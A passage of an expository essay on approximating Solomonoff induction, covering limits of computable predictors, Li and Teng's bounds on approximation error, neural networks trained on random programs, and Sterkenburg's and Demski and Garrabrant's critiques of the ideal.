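A better reply is that the ideal probabilities are a person's real beliefs and the approximation is a tool for reporting them, much as someone can write 3.14 and mean π. But nobody can know how far a computed forecast is from the Solomonoff predictor's, whereas we do know the error in 3.14. It is also unclear how a brain or a computer could hold beliefs it can't compute. The dilemma is most damaging to the claim that the universal prior is objective. Someone who accepts that the choice of machine is subjective can use an approximation without needing it to converge with everyone else's.

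### Close on average, far off in one universe

An approximation might still forecast almost as well as the ideal. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected total log loss is at most η bits more than the mixture's. They take this expectation over data from the mixture itself, which amounts to choosing a source at random according to its prior weight and showing both predictors its output.

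Averaged over sources in the same way, the approximation's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η ln 2. If η is 0.001 bits, the excess is at most about 0.0007 over the entire future.

In a single universe, a predictor close to the ideal can do far worse than the ideal. Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, some predictor within η of the ideal has a total squared error of at least η × 2^K, up to a constant factor, where K is the source's complexity. The ideal predictor's error grows only in proportion to K.

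Their proof uses a predictor that forecasts badly only after a rare beginning. Take a deterministic universe whose program is 40 bits long, and suppose the mixture gives its opening stretch of data a probability of 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. Copy the ideal predictor exactly, except that if the data begin with that stretch and continue as this universe does, the next 1.1 billion forecasts are all 50%. Each altered forecast is used with a probability of at most 2^-40 and adds at most one bit of loss when it is. The expected extra loss under the mixture is therefore at most 1.1 billion × 2^-40, or 0.001 bits. But in this universe, the altered predictor loses one bit on each of those 1.1 billion forecasts, while the ideal predictor loses at most 40 bits in total.

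Li and Teng show that a predictor can be close to the ideal on average and still have a disastrous flaw. They choose a different bad predictor for each universe, so they haven't shown that every close approximation has one. If the program for an exact copy of our universe takes 16,800 bits, as guessed earlier, its weight is about 1 in 10^5057. A predictor's average loss would have to be within roughly that fraction of a bit of the ideal predictor's before the average guaranteed anything useful about our universe.

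No computable predictor can even keep its expected extra loss below a fixed η forever. The contrary sequence from Putnam's theorem has positive weight in the mixture, and a computable predictor loses at least one bit on it at every step. So for computable predictors, the theorem is useful only over limited stretches of data. These stretches may be long enough, because if the contrary sequence has a program of 10,100 bits, it adds only about 2^-10100 bits to the expected loss at each step.

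Li and Teng suggest ways to reduce the danger. A designer can protect important kinds of data by including more of them in training. If a family of sources makes up 10% of the training data, the part of the error limit that comes from approximation is proportional to 10η for the family as a whole, however rare the family was under the original prior. The predictor can still do badly on a single member of the family. The designer can also train on the square of the log loss, which penalizes very bad forecasts more heavily. The limit then grows roughly with the square root of η × 2^K.

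### Training neural networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate Solomonoff prediction with neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to reduce errors. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained the networks to predict the outputs. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on such data is the mixture of all the programs that could have produced it. A perfectly trained network would therefore forecast like a Solomonoff predictor limited to those programs, without running any of them.

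The programs were written in a language with seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested five network designs in three sizes, training each version three times from different starting points. Each training run used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

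They also trained networks on two easier sources of data. In one, the probability of each bit depended on a limited number of preceding bits, and mathematicians already knew the best possible predictor. The largest transformers matched it, as did the largest LSTMs, an older design that reads symbols one at a time and carries a memory forward. But on sequences four times longer than those used in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best.

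Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss on the random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on it, based on the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger ones generally did better. The ideal predictor's loss is also below the limit, but by an unknown amount, so the results don't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

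Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of the ideal predictor. A program limited to 1,000 steps also falls far short of an exact copy of a universe.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe two later projects. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of random programs alongside the predictor. Shaw and colleagues (2026) trained a network to approximate a related method, which searches for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data. Ebtekar and colleagues add that synthetic data can't fully explain why these networks do well on new sequences. By the No Free Lunch argument, no amount of training data determines how a network behaves on unseen inputs, so part of their success must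 come from a preference built into the network or its training method.

### How much work simplicity does

Sterkenburg isn't convinced that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, contributes anything to the predictor's success, even though the universal prior seems to support the principle. The proof that the predictor succeeds on every computable source uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight, regardless of which have the most.

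A universal prior can also come from weights that favor some longer programs over shorter ones. Suppose we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with 70% probability. A program of twenty 1s then has about 135 times the weight of a program of ten 0s, although it is twice as long. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that any prior produced this way is also an ordinary universal prior, with fair coin tosses, on some other machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a similar result and used this to get 137 times as many interesting programs, by making some programs more likely than others while keeping the prior universal.

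Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a partial reply. The total probability is finite, but one can add complications to a hypothesis without limit, so sufficiently complicated hypotheses must get very little weight. As a character in the dialogue objects, this argument works for any way of counting complications, so it doesn't show that program length is the right measure.

The weights affect how quickly the predictor learns, since the limit on its log loss depends on the weight of the true program. A preference for short programs therefore helps if the universe has a short program on the chosen machine, but the theory doesn't prove that it has one.

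On the forum, gjm settles for treating the preference as a promising rule of thumb. When two theories explain the same observations, the rule is to favor the one whose shortest program seems shorter. The evidence for this rule is that similar rules have worked well before, but Ebtekar and colleagues say that this kind of evidence can't justify a learner's original preference.

### Approximating the wrong thing

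Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method", although some people see the Solomonoff predictor as the best compromise between learning every computable pattern and being computable. Its forecasts aren't computable, but a program can keep approximating them for as long as you like. The estimate may still change after a forecast is due, so the user needs a rule for when to stop. If a program can follow the rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's theorem it can't learn every computable pattern. If no program can follow the rule, the user has no way to get the forecasts.

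Sterkenburg also thinks approximating the ideal is an almost empty goal, because any computable method already does so on some universal machine. For example, Laplace's rule never learns to predict 010101…, but a designer could build a universal machine on which it is the only program short enough to fall within an approximation's limits. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg would rather researchers study the particular biases of the methods they use.

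The best reply is to choose the machine first, so that Li and Teng's η measures how close a method is to the ideal. On any ordinary machine, the alternating sequence has a large weight, so Laplace's rule does badly. But this reply needs an argument that the machine is ordinary, and to Sterkenburg such arguments look like arguments for a particular bias. Similarly, there is evidence that neural networks tend to favor functions whose outputs are easy to compress, but Sterkenburg considers this an interesting fact about one kind of bias and one kind of compression, and thinks linking it to Solomonoff's theory adds no explanation.

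Demski and Garrabrant accept that the ideal describes one part of realistic reasoning, which is updating roughly as Bayes's rule requires over a good enough set of hypotheses. They object that embedded agents also face problems that are "different in kind". These agents must forecast before they have worked out what their own theories imply, and their forecasts can change what happens. Approximating the Solomonoff predictor more closely doesn't address either problem, because neither arises for the ideal predictor.

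These two problems affect some forecasts more than others. Neither arises when forecasting an eclipse. A central bank faces both, because it has no exact model of the economy to run and the prices it forecasts depend partly on what people expect after reading the forecast.
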